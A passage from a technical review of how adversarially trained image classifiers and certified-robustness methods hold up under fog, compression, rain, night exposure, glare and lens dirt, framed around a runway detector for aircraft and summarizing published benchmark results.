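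*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023) measures sensitivity by taking the gradient of the network with respect to its input image and splitting it into frequencies, which avoids having to choose a size for the stripe pattern. It finds that networks are consistently sensitive to particular frequencies, which depend on the dataset, the training method and the architecture. A heat map from small photographs of animals and vehicles may therefore be a poor guide to the sensitivity of a runway detector. A distant runway covers few pixels, so much of what distinguishes it may lie at high frequencies, which adversarial training makes a network less sensitive to.

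### JPEG compression

JPEG compression saves space mainly by discarding fine detail, so if the frequency account is right, adversarial training should help. It does in all but one of the comparisons. On CIFAR-10-C, the gain is 11 points at an L2 radius of 0.1 and about 8 points for the network at 8/255 that Ford and colleagues tested. On ImageNet-C, the ResNet-50 gains 3 points and AlexNet gains 8, but the ResNet-152 loses 2.5.

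These gains come from still images, and video compression, which also reuses parts of neighboring frames, leaves other artifacts. The gains still matter for an aircraft camera because compression and fog can occur together. The published ImageNet-C fog images combine the two because they are JPEGs. Ford and colleagues compared a standard network with one trained on Gaussian noise, first on fog added in memory and then on the published files.

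| Densest fog on ImageNet-C | Standard | Trained on Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| Fog added in memory | 51.0% | 39.6% |
| Published JPEG files | 42.9% | 40.3% |

Compression lowered the standard network's score by eight points but did not lower the noise-trained network's, so the gap between them shrank from 11 points to less than 3. In light fog, the noise-trained network scored slightly higher on the compressed images, at 62.9% against 61.3%. How much noise training hurts performance in fog therefore depends on whether the camera system compresses its images, and a test on uncompressed foggy images could overstate the harm.

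This does not strengthen the case for adversarial training, because the ResNets' falls to 5.8% and 4.6% in fog were measured on the compressed files. Those figures already include any benefit from better handling of compression.

### Training on noise that resembles fog

If frequency were the whole explanation, training a network on low-frequency noise should make it more robust to fog. *A Fourier Perspective* tested this on CIFAR-10 by adding "fog noise" to the training images. This is random noise whose strength at each frequency matches the average change that the benchmark's fog makes at that frequency.

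| Fog severity | Standard training | Training on fog noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.1% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 94.8% | 87.3% |
| 3 | 94.0% | 81.2% |
| 4 | 90.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 74.3% | 46.3% |

Accuracy in fog fell at every severity, by 28 points at the highest. Yet the heat map showed that the training had made the network more robust to individual low-frequency stripes, as intended. Training a network to be robust to the frequencies that make up a corruption is therefore not enough to make it robust to the corruption itself.

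The researchers suggest that most of the useful content in photographs lies at low frequencies, so a network can learn to ignore high frequencies with little loss of accuracy but cannot ignore low ones. In a separate ImageNet experiment, they found that accuracy drops much faster when a filter removes low frequencies than when it removes high ones. This result fits their explanation, but they offer the explanation only as a hypothesis and did not test it on the network trained with fog noise.

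Another likely reason is that a spectrum omits how fog's effect depends on the scene, because it records only the average strength of the change at each frequency. Fog noise adds random light and dark patches regardless of what is underneath, whereas real fog brightens dark surfaces more than light ones and shrinks the difference between them. A network trained on random patches learns to rely less on gradual changes in brightness, which may be all that remains visible through fog. Rusak and colleagues propose a related improvement to their own noise training, letting the noise multiply the image's values as well as add to them.

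Training a runway detector on images that match one statistic of bad weather can do harm. A developer who trains on artificial fog would need to test the detector on fog images made some other way, and preferably on real ones.

### Why the argument from noise does not extend to fog

Ford and colleagues link errors in noise to attacks with a formula that assumes the classifier's boundary is flat, so it is only an approximation. They also give a version that holds for a boundary of any shape.

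This version measures the distance to the nearest misclassified image from each noisy copy of a photograph instead of from the clean original. With σ and μ again standing for the strength of the noise and the error rate in it, a theorem called the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits the median of these distances:

$$\text{median distance} \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu) \qquad \text{for } \mu < \tfrac{1}{2}$$

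The theorem holds because, among all regions of image space that contain a share μ of the noisy copies, a region with a flat edge has the fewest other noisy copies close to it. A flat boundary is therefore the best case for the classifier. With any other boundary, the typical noisy image is at least as close to an error.

Because Φ⁻¹ changes slowly, a classifier's noisy images can be far from its errors, and so hard to attack, only if its error rate in noise is extremely low. With σ = 0.6, Ford and colleagues calculate that the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the distance to exceed 5. The five networks they tested came close to the limit, and adversarial training on CIFAR-10 moved the errors further away mainly by reducing the error rate in noise.

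In one ImageNet example with noise of σ = 0.08, a typical noisy copy lies 31.4 from the original photograph, and the model classified 0.1% of the copies as a miniature poodle. If the decision boundary were flat, the nearest image classified as a miniature poodle would be 0.246 from the photograph. PGD found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong class found an error at 0.024, about a tenth of the distance predicted for the poodle class.

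All of this depends on a property of Gaussian noise that fog lacks. Noise has no preferred direction, so it moves the image by about σ toward any flat boundary, wherever that boundary lies. If training moves the boundary further away, fewer noisy copies will cross it. Fog moves the image in a particular direction, and its effect depends on the angle between that direction and the shortest path to the boundary. If fog moves the image a distance L, the angle is θ and the boundary is at a distance d, the image crosses when

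$$L\cos\theta > d$$

Adversarial training raises d, but it can also change θ. As an invented example, suppose that fog moves an image by L = 10, and that a standard network has d = 0.2 and cos θ = 0.01. The fog moves the image 0.1 toward the boundary, so the network still gets it right. If adversarial training raises d to 0.8 but also raises cos θ to 0.1, the fog moves the image 1.0 toward the boundary, and the network gets it wrong. Under noise with σ = 0.1, the same training reduces errors from about 2% to practically none. A real boundary is unlikely to stay flat over a distance as long as L.

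There is some evidence that the angle changes in this way. An attacker looks for the shortest path to the boundary, and *A Fourier Perspective* found that successful PGD perturbations spread over all frequencies against a standard network but were concentrated at low frequencies, as natural images are, against an adversarially trained one. Fog also acts mostly at low frequencies, so it probably points more directly at the adversarially trained network's boundary than at the standard network's. This would reconcile the two papers, since adversarial training could move the boundary further away in nearly every direction and still bring it closer in the direction of fog.

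### How far haze moves a pixel

The size of the change gives another way to compare fog with an attack. The usual equation for haze is

$$I = tJ + (1-t)A, \qquad t = e^{-\beta d}$$

J is the brightness of a surface without haze, A is the brightness of the haze, and I is what the camera records. t is the fraction of the surface's light that reaches the camera. It falls as the distance d and the attenuation coefficient β increase, where β measures the density of the haze.

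The same equation relates visibility to β. A dark object seen against the horizon keeps a fraction t of its contrast. If an observer can just make it out when 5% of the contrast is left, the visibility V is the distance at which e^(−βV) = 0.05, which gives V = 2.996/β, or about 3/β. A 2% threshold gives 3.9/β, so the rule of three depends on using the 5% threshold.

Consider a runway surface with J = 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, haze with A = 0.9 and a camera 1 km away. At a visibility of 5 km, the calculation runs:

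- β = 3/5 = 0.6 per kilometer
- t = e^(−0.6) = 0.549
- I = 0.549 × 0.3 + 0.451 × 0.9 = 0.571
- change in the pixel = 0.571 − 0.3 = 0.271, or 69/255

The common ImageNet radius for attacks is 4/255, so this haze moves the pixel about seventeen times too far. It is also hardly bad weather. The same calculation for other visibilities gives:

| Visibility | Share of runway light reaching the camera | Change in the runway pixel |
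|---|---|---|
| 50 km | 94% | 9/255 |
| 10 km | 74% | 40/255 |
| 5 km | 55% | 69/255 |
| 1 km | 5% | 145/255 |

Haze reaches the 4/255 limit when (1 − t) × 0.6 = 0.0157, which gives t = 0.974, β = 0.0265 per kilometer and a visibility of about 113 km, or about 148 km with the 2% threshold. A single runway pixel beyond the limit puts the whole image outside the 4/255 ball.

This comparison is slightly unfair because real training photographs already contain some haze, but starting from a photograph taken at 10 km visibility changes the result little. A change of 4/255 in the same pixel then corresponds to visibility falling to about 8.9 km. A guarantee within 4/255 therefore covers almost none of the weather that an aircraft would meet, though a certificate that treats fog density as the variable could cover more.

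However, the size of a corruption alone does not explain why fog is harmful. The network that Kireev and colleagues trained at an L2 radius of 0.1 improved on twelve of the fifteen corruptions, although those corruptions were also far larger than the radius. Fog differs because it also reduces contrast, and adversarial training may teach a network to ignore small contrasts.

Suppose the grass beside the runway has a brightness of 0.2, so that the two surfaces differ by 0.1, or about 25/255. An attacker with a radius of 4/255 can darken one surface and lighten the other, closing a gap of up to 8/255, so the runway's edge survives in clear air. At 5 km visibility and a distance of 2 km, t is 0.30 and the gap shrinks to 7.7/255, which the attacker could erase. A network that has learned from clear photographs to ignore differences this small would probably ignore the runway too, while a standard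 network could still use the faint edge.

This argument is an inference from the arithmetic, and it and the frequency account could both be true. If the argument is right, the loss should grow with the radius and the density of the fog, as it does in the CIFAR-10 results. The contrast corruption is the closest thing to a direct test because it shrinks the differences between surfaces without adding a fog pattern. Under this corruption, accuracy falls with every increase in radius that Kireev and colleagues tried, including the smallest.

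## What is known about real rain, night, glare and dirty lenses?

Adversarially trained networks do badly on clear photographs with synthetic fog added, but the link between synthetic fog and the real weather a camera records on approach is only partly established. Ordinary networks have mostly done better than adversarially trained ones on several sets of real photographs. However, those photographs differ from the training data in background, viewpoint or the moment they were taken, and none of the sets isolates the effect of weather.

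### Do synthetic scores predict real ones?

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, tested this for semantic segmentation, in which a network labels every pixel of an image as road, car, sky and so on. They took networks trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes, and scored each one on Cityscapes images with the fifteen standard corruptions at severity 3 and on ACDC, a set of driving photographs taken in real fog, rain and snow and at night. They then calculated the correlation between the two scores across networks, where 1 means that one score predicts the other exactly and 0 means no linear relation.

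| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all fifteen | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that synthetic corruptions are a reliable proxy on average but not for every condition, and fog is one of the exceptions. Based on the squared correlation, scores on synthetic fog account for about 12% of the differences between networks in real fog. Scores on synthetic frost, which overlays a semi-transparent photograph of ice, account for 46%. The weak result for night is less surprising, because the benchmark's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

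These correlations describe how networks rank against each other, and the main results do not separate adversarially trained networks from ordinary ones. They therefore cannot show whether a classifier whose accuracy falls from 46% to 6% in synthetic fog would lose as much in real fog. The weak correlation is a reason to doubt the size of that loss, but it does not suggest that the real loss would be smaller.

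Part of the 0.759 may also arise because a network that is better overall tends to do better on any set of images. Testing whether a training method adds robustness requires removing that effect.

### Effective robustness

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a way to do this. They evaluated 204 ImageNet networks in 213 test conditions. Among the 78 networks trained without any robustness method, accuracy on the usual test set almost perfectly predicted accuracy on ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of that test set. All 78 lost accuracy on the new images, but they lost it along a common line. Effective robustness is a network's height above that line:

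$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here acc₁ is the accuracy of network f on the standard test set, acc₂ is its accuracy on the shifted test set, and β gives the accuracy on the shifted set that an ordinary network with the same standard accuracy would reach. Taori and colleagues fit β separately for each shift, after rescaling accuracies to stretch differences near 0% and 100%.

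A network can sit above the line and still be worse than the one it replaces, so they add relative robustness. It compares a network f′, trained with a robustness method, with the same network f trained without it:

$$\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

In an invented example, an ordinary network scores 76% on standard images and 60% on shifted ones, and adversarial training changes these to 60% and 50%. If the line predicts 42% for an ordinary network with a standard accuracy of 60%, effective robustness is +8 points and relative robustness is −10. After adversarial training, the network loses 10 points on shifted images instead of 16, but the original network is still more accurate on them. Taori and colleagues require a useful method to score above zero on both measures.

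Adversarially trained networks showed much the same pattern on video. The test starts from one frame and takes the network's worst answer within a neighborhood of 20 frames that look nearly identical to the human eye.

| Video test set | Average effective robustness | Average relative robustness (ResNet-50) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust | +6.7 points | −8.5 points |
| YTBB-Robust | +4.9 points | −0.7 points |

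Changes between neighboring video frames are the only real shifts on which Taori and colleagues found a broad benefit from adversarial training. These changes are usually small, like those used in the training. Stable output would be useful on approach, where a flickering detection makes the estimated position jump. However, on ImageNet-Vid-Robust, ordinary networks were still correct more often than adversarially trained ones on the worst frame in each group of neighbors.

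Robustness methods of all kinds helped little or not at all on shifts between datasets, such as ImageNetV2. Only training on larger and more varied image collections helped on several natural shifts, and its gains were small. In the best case, the accuracy drop on ImageNetV2 shrank from 8.6% to 7.5%.

One result on ImageNet-R, the set of paintings and sculptures, goes the other way. A network trained with PGD, with extra layers that filter noise from its internal signals, had an effective robustness of 22.7 points and a relative robustness of 5.7. Kireev and colleagues had found no gain on the same test set, but they used radii chosen for corruption accuracy and only a hundred training classes. Paintings keep an object's shape and change its texture, which may suit a network that ignores fine detail. It is unclear what this implies for a runway at night.

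Taori and colleagues also checked whether effective robustness (what remains after removing the effect of standard accuracy) to synthetic changes predicts effective robustness on ImageNetV2. The correlation was 0.24 for corruptions and −0.05 for norm-bounded attacks. Agnihotri and colleagues found a correlation of 0.759, but they compared raw scores. Both results can hold if good networks do well in most conditions while methods aimed at one condition seldom help in another. This explanation is only plausible, because the two studies also used different tasks and real images.

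### Reliance on backgrounds

A network may recognize an object partly by its surroundings. For example, it may use water in the background to identify ducks, which works in most photographs but can fail when a duck is on a lawn. Researchers call such a cue a spurious feature, and they call the properties of the object itself core features. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022) argue in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness* that adversarial training can make a network rely more on spurious features.

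Their theory uses a linear model, which multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The true answer Y depends on the core features alone, but the spurious ones are correlated with them. An attacker may change the features X by any δ whose Lp norm is at most ε. For a model with weights θ, the worst squared error that the attacker can cause is

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_p\le\varepsilon}\big(Y-\langle X+\delta,\theta\rangle\big)^2=\big(|Y-\langle X,\theta\rangle|+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2,\qquad \tfrac1p+\tfrac1q=1$$

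The attacker adds ε‖θ‖_q to an error that the model would make anyway. If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, averaging over the data gives

$$L_{p,\varepsilon}(\theta)=c_2\,\sigma_\theta^2+\big(c_1\sigma_\theta+\varepsilon\|\theta\|_q\big)^2$$

where σ_θ is the standard deviation of the model's ordinary error, c₁ is √(2/π), about 0.80, and c₂ is 1 − c₁², about 0.36. Adversarial training therefore trades ordinary accuracy against a small weight norm, and which norm must be small depends on the attack.

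If one core feature and one background feature always have the same value in the training data, a model that puts a weight of 1 on the core feature makes the same predictions on clean data as a model that puts 0.5 on each.

| Attack | Norm of the weights that must be small | Weight 1 on the core feature | Weight 0.5 on each |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Largest weight | 1 | 0.5 |
| L2 | Straight-line length | 1 | 0.71 |
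| L∞ | Sum of the weights | 1 | 1 |

Using the background helps a model resist L1 and L2 attacks, because the attacker has to divide a fixed budget between two features. Spreading the weight across both features doesn't help against an L∞ attacker, who can change each one by the full ε, unless the background feature has a larger scale. If its values are three times as large, a weight of one third has the same effect on the output, the sum of the weights falls to 0.33, and the model does better using the background alone.

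Moayeri and colleagues found this pattern in simulations with two core and three spurious features. When they broke the correlation by adding random noise to how the spurious features were generated, performance fell more for models that used all five features than for models restricted to the core ones. They acknowledge that the theory assumes core and spurious features are cleanly separated, which they are not in photographs.

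Their experiments used twenty adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers, covering two ResNet designs, L2 and L∞ attacks, and five radii for each. Two of the tests paste objects onto new backgrounds. ImageNet-9 compares accuracy when the new background comes from an image of the same class with accuracy when it comes from a random class. Waterbirds compares accuracy on birds over their usual background, land or water, with accuracy on birds over the other. In both, the gap measures how much accuracy the classifier loses when the background doesn't match the object.

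| Test | L2-trained networks with a larger gap than the standard network | L∞-trained networks with a larger gap |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-9 | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Waterbirds | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The evidence is strong for L2 training and nearly evenly split for L∞, roughly as the theory suggests. The largest reported effect is for an L2 ResNet-50 at ε = 5, which lost 18.9% of its accuracy when the backgrounds were randomized, compared with 9.7% for the standard ResNet-50. The gaps grew almost steadily with the radius, so a network trained at a small radius probably loses less accuracy.

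Moayeri and colleagues also compared ImageNet-C with ObjectNet, a set of photographs people took of household objects in their own homes, at odd angles and against unusual backgrounds. All the networks kept roughly the same fraction of their standard accuracy on ImageNet-C, but the adversarially trained networks kept a smaller fraction than the standard ones on ObjectNet. Moayeri and colleagues attribute this to noise and blur degrading both object and background, while a photograph taken at home changes only the background and the pose. The ImageNet-C result is an average over fifteen corruptions, so networks can still lose much of their accuracy in fog.

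This matters because real weather also changes backgrounds. Snow on the ground turns the grass beside a runway white, and night hides most of the surroundings. The benchmark's snow program draws flakes over an otherwise unchanged scene, so it would not reveal whether a detector relies on the color of the grass to find runways. Results from classifiers of birds and household objects cannot show whether runway detectors do this.

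Wang, Pan and Wang (2026), in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*, found conditions under which adversarial perturbations reduce reliance on spurious features. Their data have one feature that always matches the label and a spurious one that matches it with probability ζ. Each feature also has a separability, which measures how far apart the two classes are relative to the spread within them. Standard adversarial training is hard to analyze because the perturbations change at every step, so they instead train a linear classifier on clean data, perturb the data once to raise that classifier's error, and train a second classifier on the result. They then test both classifiers on data in which the spurious feature matches the label only half the time.

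Small L∞ perturbations improved accuracy on the balanced test data when the training data were moderately biased, across a broad range of separabilities. With heavily biased data, they helped only when the core feature was easier to separate than the spurious one. When the spurious feature was easier to separate, both L2 and L∞ perturbations reduced accuracy.

As a small example of the heavily biased case, suppose the two classes lie at +2 and −2 on the core feature and at +1 and −1 on the background. An L∞ attack of 0.5 moves both features toward zero by the same amount, which removes a quarter of the core feature's signal and half of the background's. The attack therefore favors a classifier that relies more on the core feature, or more on the background if the values are swapped.

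Wang and colleagues saw the same pattern when they recalculated the perturbations at every training step. But all their experiments use linear classifiers on artificial data with two features, and they say that separability is hard to measure in real data. A developer could not tell from their paper which case a set of runway images falls into. For now, the L2 result of Moayeri and colleagues is the better guide because it comes from photographs and full-size networks. The effect of L∞ training on background reliance is still unknown.

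### Rain and water droplets

Falling raindrops leave streaks in an image because they move while the shutter is open. During a 1/500-second exposure, a drop moves about 14 cm relative to an aircraft flying at 70 m/s. Drops that settle on the lens or window stay in view for many frames. Each one bends light from another part of the scene toward the sensor and, because the camera is focused far away, appears as a soft, distorted patch. A 5 mm drop on a window 5 cm in front of the lens spans almost 6 degrees, whereas a 45-meter-wide runway seen from 2 km spans about 1.3 degrees, so one drop can hide most of the runway.

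ACDC and the test footage of Michaelis and colleagues both contain real rain on roads. Agnihotri and colleagues could not match ACDC's rain to a synthetic version, because rain is not among the fifteen corruptions. Taori and colleagues and Moayeri and colleagues compared adversarial with ordinary training, but neither comparison included a set of real rain images, so they don't show the effect of adversarial training in rain. Results for noise or snow can't be used instead, because neither imitates a drop that moves parts of the scene to the wrong place.

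### Night and low exposure

In the dark, a camera collects too little light, and each way of compensating degrades the image. Photons arrive at random, so a pixel that collects N of them varies by about √N from one exposure to the next, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. Raising the ISO amplifies this noise along with the signal. A longer exposure collects more photons but adds motion blur. If a camera with 32 pixels per degree rotates at one degree per second, the image smears by about half a pixel in 1/60 second and by eight pixels in a quarter of a second. A wider aperture admits more light but reduces the depth of field.

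Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, measured the effect of camera settings with a real camera. They displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a screen in a dark room and photographed the screen with the ceiling lamps on and off, using automatic exposure and many manual combinations of ISO, shutter speed and aperture. The resulting dataset, ImageNet-ES, has 202,000 images. Its test half uses 27 manual combinations, with ISO from 250 to 16,000, shutter speeds from 1/4 to 1/1000 of a second, and apertures from f/5 to f/16. Multiplied together, these ranges make the brightest setting about 160,000 times as bright as the darkest, so some frames are nearly black and others nearly white.

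| Network | Original images | Automatic exposure | Average of 27 settings | Best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3% | 32.2% | 50.2% | 80.1% |
| ResNet-50, extra data and augmentation | 87.0% | 53.3% | 61.4% | 84.0% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 88.1% | 51.4% | 58.1% | 83.8% |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7% | 84.3% | 79.6% | 94.2% |

The camera's settings mattered far more than the lamps. With automatic exposure, the ResNet-50 scored 34.4% with the lamps on and 30.0% with them off, while the best manual settings gave about 79% in both cases. Automatic exposure is designed to produce pictures that please people, and it did worse for this network than the average manual setting. The "best" column is an upper limit, because Baek and colleagues picked that setting by its accuracy on the test images. DINOv2-g, a network with 1.1 billion parameters pretrained on 142 million images, lost much less accuracy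 than the small networks, which is consistent with Taori and colleagues' conclusion about the value of more data.

ImageNet-ES also directly tests whether training that helps on synthetic corruptions helps with a real camera. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 in several ways. AugMix and DeepAugment distort the training images digitally.

| Fine-tuning | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
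| Cropping, resizing and flipping | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| With simple color changes added | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| With AugMix and DeepAugment added as well | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Cropping, resizing and flipping, with half the images from the real camera | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| All of the above | 57.9% | 53.7% |

In a fine-tuning experiment, adding AugMix and DeepAugment raised accuracy on synthetic corruptions by almost six points but slightly lowered it on the real camera's images. Adding photographs taken with that camera raised accuracy on its images by about six points. In the same paper's comparison of ready-made networks, a ResNet-50 with both augmentations beat the plain one by 11 points on the 27 manual camera settings. That network had also been trained on a much larger dataset, which may explain the difference. The fine-tuning experiment is better evidence because it changes one thing at a time.

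Neither table includes an adversarially trained network, so the ImageNet-ES results do not yet show how adversarial training affects accuracy at poor exposures. The dataset is public, so this could be tested without taking new photographs. Gains on Gaussian noise are not a reliable guide to the answer, because an underexposed image is not only noisy but has also lost the detail that fell below the sensor's threshold.

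Photographs of a screen are an odd model of night because a screen emits its own light. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced ImageNet-ES Diverse, a set of 192,000 images taken under six lighting arrangements. According to *Measurement Plasticity* (2025), these are photographs of printed pictures, which only reflect light. A runway at night has both lamps that emit light and markings that reflect it.

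The 2025 paper also proposes Lens, a method that improves accuracy without changing the network. Lens takes several exposures of the same scene and keeps the one on which the network is most confident. Accuracy rose by up to 47.58%. Capture took 0.16 seconds, during which an aircraft flying at 70 m/s travels about 11 meters. Lens depends on the network being more confident when it is right. That held for the three ordinary networks that Baek and colleagues checked, but a network that is confidently wrong would make Lens choose the wrong exposure.

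ACDC and the driving footage that Michaelis and colleagues used are the closest real data for outdoor scenes at night. The correlation between synthetic brightness and real night is only 0.270, so a good brightness score is not a reliable sign of good night performance.

### Sun glare and flare

On an approach toward a low sun, the camera has to record the sun and the runway in one frame. The sun's disc is at least tens of thousands of times brighter than the runway, a range few sensors can capture. Pixels around the sun saturate and lose all detail, and automatic exposure may darken the rest of the picture to compensate. Light also scatters inside the lens and spreads a pale veil over the scene, while reflections between the glass elements add bright spots or rings, known as flare, that move across the image as the aircraft turns.

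ImageNet-ES, ACDC and the natural shifts that Taori and colleagues tested cannot show whether adversarial training helps or hurts in glare. ImageNet-ES includes overexposed frames, but its light comes from a screen and overhead lamps, not the sun. ACDC covers only night, fog, rain and snow, and Agnihotri and colleagues note that it leaves out many other conditions. The shifts that Taori and colleagues tested have no category for glare.

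Scattered light from glare lowers contrast, as haze does, but flare also adds bright shapes with their own edges, and saturated pixels carry no information. The fog result may therefore not apply to glare, which could be better or worse than fog for an adversarially trained detector.

### Dirt and ice on the lens

Dust, insects and dried spray on the lens are too close to be in focus, so they appear as blurred patches. These are usually darker than the scene but can light up when the camera faces the sun. Ice spreads over the glass, scatters and bends light, and can eventually block the view. Dirt and ice both stay at the same place in the image. Most noise changes in every frame, so averaging over frames reduces it, but a patch of dirt produces the same error each time until the runway moves out from behind it. Requiring several detections in a row before trusting one therefore protects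 a landing system less against dirt than against noise.

Among the benchmark corruptions, only frost and spatter imitate these conditions. Frost scores may be a weak measure of performance in icing in particular, since they correlated well with performance in real fog in the study by Agnihotri and colleagues. Neither corruption reproduces how real ice bends light or thickens during a flight.

ACDC and ImageNet-ES contain no sets of images taken through dirty lenses, and neither do the natural shifts on which Taori and colleagues and Moayeri and colleagues compared training methods. A small patch of dirt resembles an attack that changes a few pixels by any amount. Training against small changes to every pixel is not designed to prepare a network for that, and its effect on real dirt would have to be measured.

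### Video compression over a datalink

When a drone sends video to a vision network running on the ground, compression may degrade the images before they reach the network, even if the camera recorded them cleanly. Uncompressed video of 1920 by 1080 pixels, at 24 bits per pixel and 30 frames a second, needs about 1.5 gigabits per second, roughly 300 times what a 5-megabit-per-second link can carry. Video codecs compress video this much by sending a complete frame only occasionally. For the frames in between, they send instructions for shifting blocks of earlier frames, plus a coarse correction. The network may therefore receive images with blocky patches, fine texture that disappears and returns, and smearing where the shifted blocks were a poor match. If the link drops data, the damage can persist until the next complete frame.

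Adversarially trained classifiers are usually more accurate than ordinary ones on JPEG images, but JPEG compression reproduces only part of the damage from video compression. The closest evidence with real video is the YTBB-Robust result of Taori and colleagues. On frames from compressed YouTube videos, adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks were on average 0.7 points less accurate than ordinary ones. The test was not designed to measure compression and did not vary the bit rate. Objects and cameras also move between frames, so the result cannot separate the effect of the codec from that of motion.

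A direct test would be inexpensive by the standards of this field. A developer could encode the same clean footage at several bit rates, delete some of the transmitted data, and compare an adversarially trained detector with an ordinary one on the decoded frames. Unlike rain or glare, this degradation can be reproduced indoors with the same codec the aircraft uses.

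## Do certified guarantees hold in fog, frost and blur?

A certificate computed on a foggy image is still mathematically valid, but it usually covers much smaller changes than one computed on a clear image, and the certified answer may be wrong. In experiments on ImageNet photographs, the average certified radius fell from 0.600 on clean images to 0.174 in defocus blur, 0.170 in frost and 0.013 in fog.

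### What a certificate proves

A certificate proves that no perturbation smaller than the certified radius changes a network's output on one particular image. One way to obtain it is to build a network whose scores can change only at a limited rate as the image changes. That maximum rate is the Lipschitz constant, L. For L2 perturbations, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the radius as

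$$r = \frac{F_y(x) - \max_{j\neq y}F_j(x)}{L\sqrt{2}}$$

The numerator is the gap between the winning class's score and the runner-up's. If L is 1 and the top two scores are 2.0 and 1.3, the radius is about 0.5.

This formula does not include the correct label. Brau and colleagues stress that a certificate shows that a prediction is stable, not that it is correct. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (2025) therefore scores networks separately on stability and accuracy.

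Suppose a network finds the runway in a clear image, with a certified radius of 0.5. Fog changes the image by far more than 0.5, so the certificate does not cover the foggy image. An engineer can run the certifier again on the foggy image, but if the network has missed the runway there, the new certificate guarantees only that it will keep missing it under any change within the new radius.

Published scores partly hide this problem because they count a certified answer only if it matches the test image's known label. A landing system has no label to check against, so a large radius in fog would not show whether the answer was right.

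### Certified radii on corrupted images

Randomized smoothing produces certificates for an ordinary network. It adds Gaussian noise to many copies of the image, has the network classify each copy and returns the most common answer. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is a lower bound on the share of copies that get this answer, the certified L2 radius is

$$r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

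This matches the formula that Ford and colleagues used to estimate the distance to the nearest error, with 1 − p as the error rate. Here it gives a guarantee for the vote as a whole, though the guarantee has a small chance of being wrong because the votes are a sample.

*A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions* (Sun, Mehra and colleagues, 2022) computes these radii on CIFAR-10-C, CIFAR-100-C (the same corruptions applied to a hundred-class dataset) and ImageNet-C, using 100,000 noisy copies per image and 99.9% confidence. The average certified radius counts a misclassified image as zero. The paper sorts the fifteen corruptions into three groups by their frequency spectra. The table shows the results for networks trained on images with Gaussian noise, the basic training method for smoothing.

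| Test images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.461 | 0.238 | 0.600 |
| High frequency (noise, pixelation, JPEG) | 0.435 | 0.208 | 0.385 |
| Middle frequency (blur, elastic distortion) | 0.353 | 0.182 | 0.228 |
| Low frequency (fog, frost, snow, brightness, contrast) | 0.301 | 0.131 | 0.155 |
| Loss from clean to low frequency | 35% | 45% | 74% |

Sun and colleagues put the low-frequency losses at 35% to 75% and conclude that these networks are not ready for deployment. The group averages understate the problem in fog because brightness alone supplies more than half of the low-frequency total. According to the supplement to *A Spectral View of Randomized Smoothing under Common Corruptions*, the average certified radius on ImageNet-C was 0.419 for brightness, 0.148 for snow, 0.027 for contrast and 0.013 for fog. Brightness also had a larger radius than high-frequency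 Gaussian noise (0.342), so the frequency of a corruption is only a rough guide to the damage.

Two stronger training methods did not remove the weakness. SmoothAdv, which adds adversarial training to smoothing, raised the average radius on CIFAR-10 from 0.461 to 0.519 for clean images and from 0.187 to 0.222 in fog. It therefore kept 43% of its clean radius in fog, compared with 41% for the basic recipe. MACER, which trains the network to maximize the radius, also kept 43%.

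Sun and colleagues found a similar weakness in a method that passes a range of possible pixel values through the network and bounds the output. On CIFAR-10, the share of images that this method classified correctly with a certified radius of at least 0.25 fell from 39.1% on clean images to 24.9% on low-frequency corruptions. With smoothing on the same type of network, the share fell by about the same proportion, from 65.0% to 42.8%.

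The average certified radius falls when the network misclassifies more images or classifies images correctly by a smaller margin, and these results don't show how much each contributed. Every certificate issued for a corrupted image is as valid as one for a clean image.

### Why fog limits any certificate

Part of the loss in fog is unavoidable. If two foggy images show the same scene, except that one has grass where the other has a runway, a network that classifies both correctly must change its answer somewhere between them. Its certified radius on the runway image therefore cannot exceed the distance between the two images. In the haze equation, fog multiplies the difference between two surfaces by t, the fraction of light that reaches the camera, so it shrinks the distance between the images by the same factor.

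For example, suppose a runway fills 200 pixels and differs from the grass by 0.1 in each color value. In clear air, the two images are √600 × 0.1 = 2.45 apart. From 2 km away, the limits are:

| Visibility | Fraction of light reaching the camera | Largest possible radius |
|---|---|---|
| Perfectly clear | 100% | 2.45 |
| 5 km | 30% | 0.74 |
| 2 km | 5% | 0.12 |

A certified radius above the limit would be a warning sign, because the network would provably give the same answer whether or not there is a runway.

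This limit probably does not explain all of the loss Sun and colleagues measured. They point out that uncertified networks trained for corruption robustness stay accurate on all three groups of corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, so the images can still be classified. Better training also enlarged the certified radii.

### FourierMix

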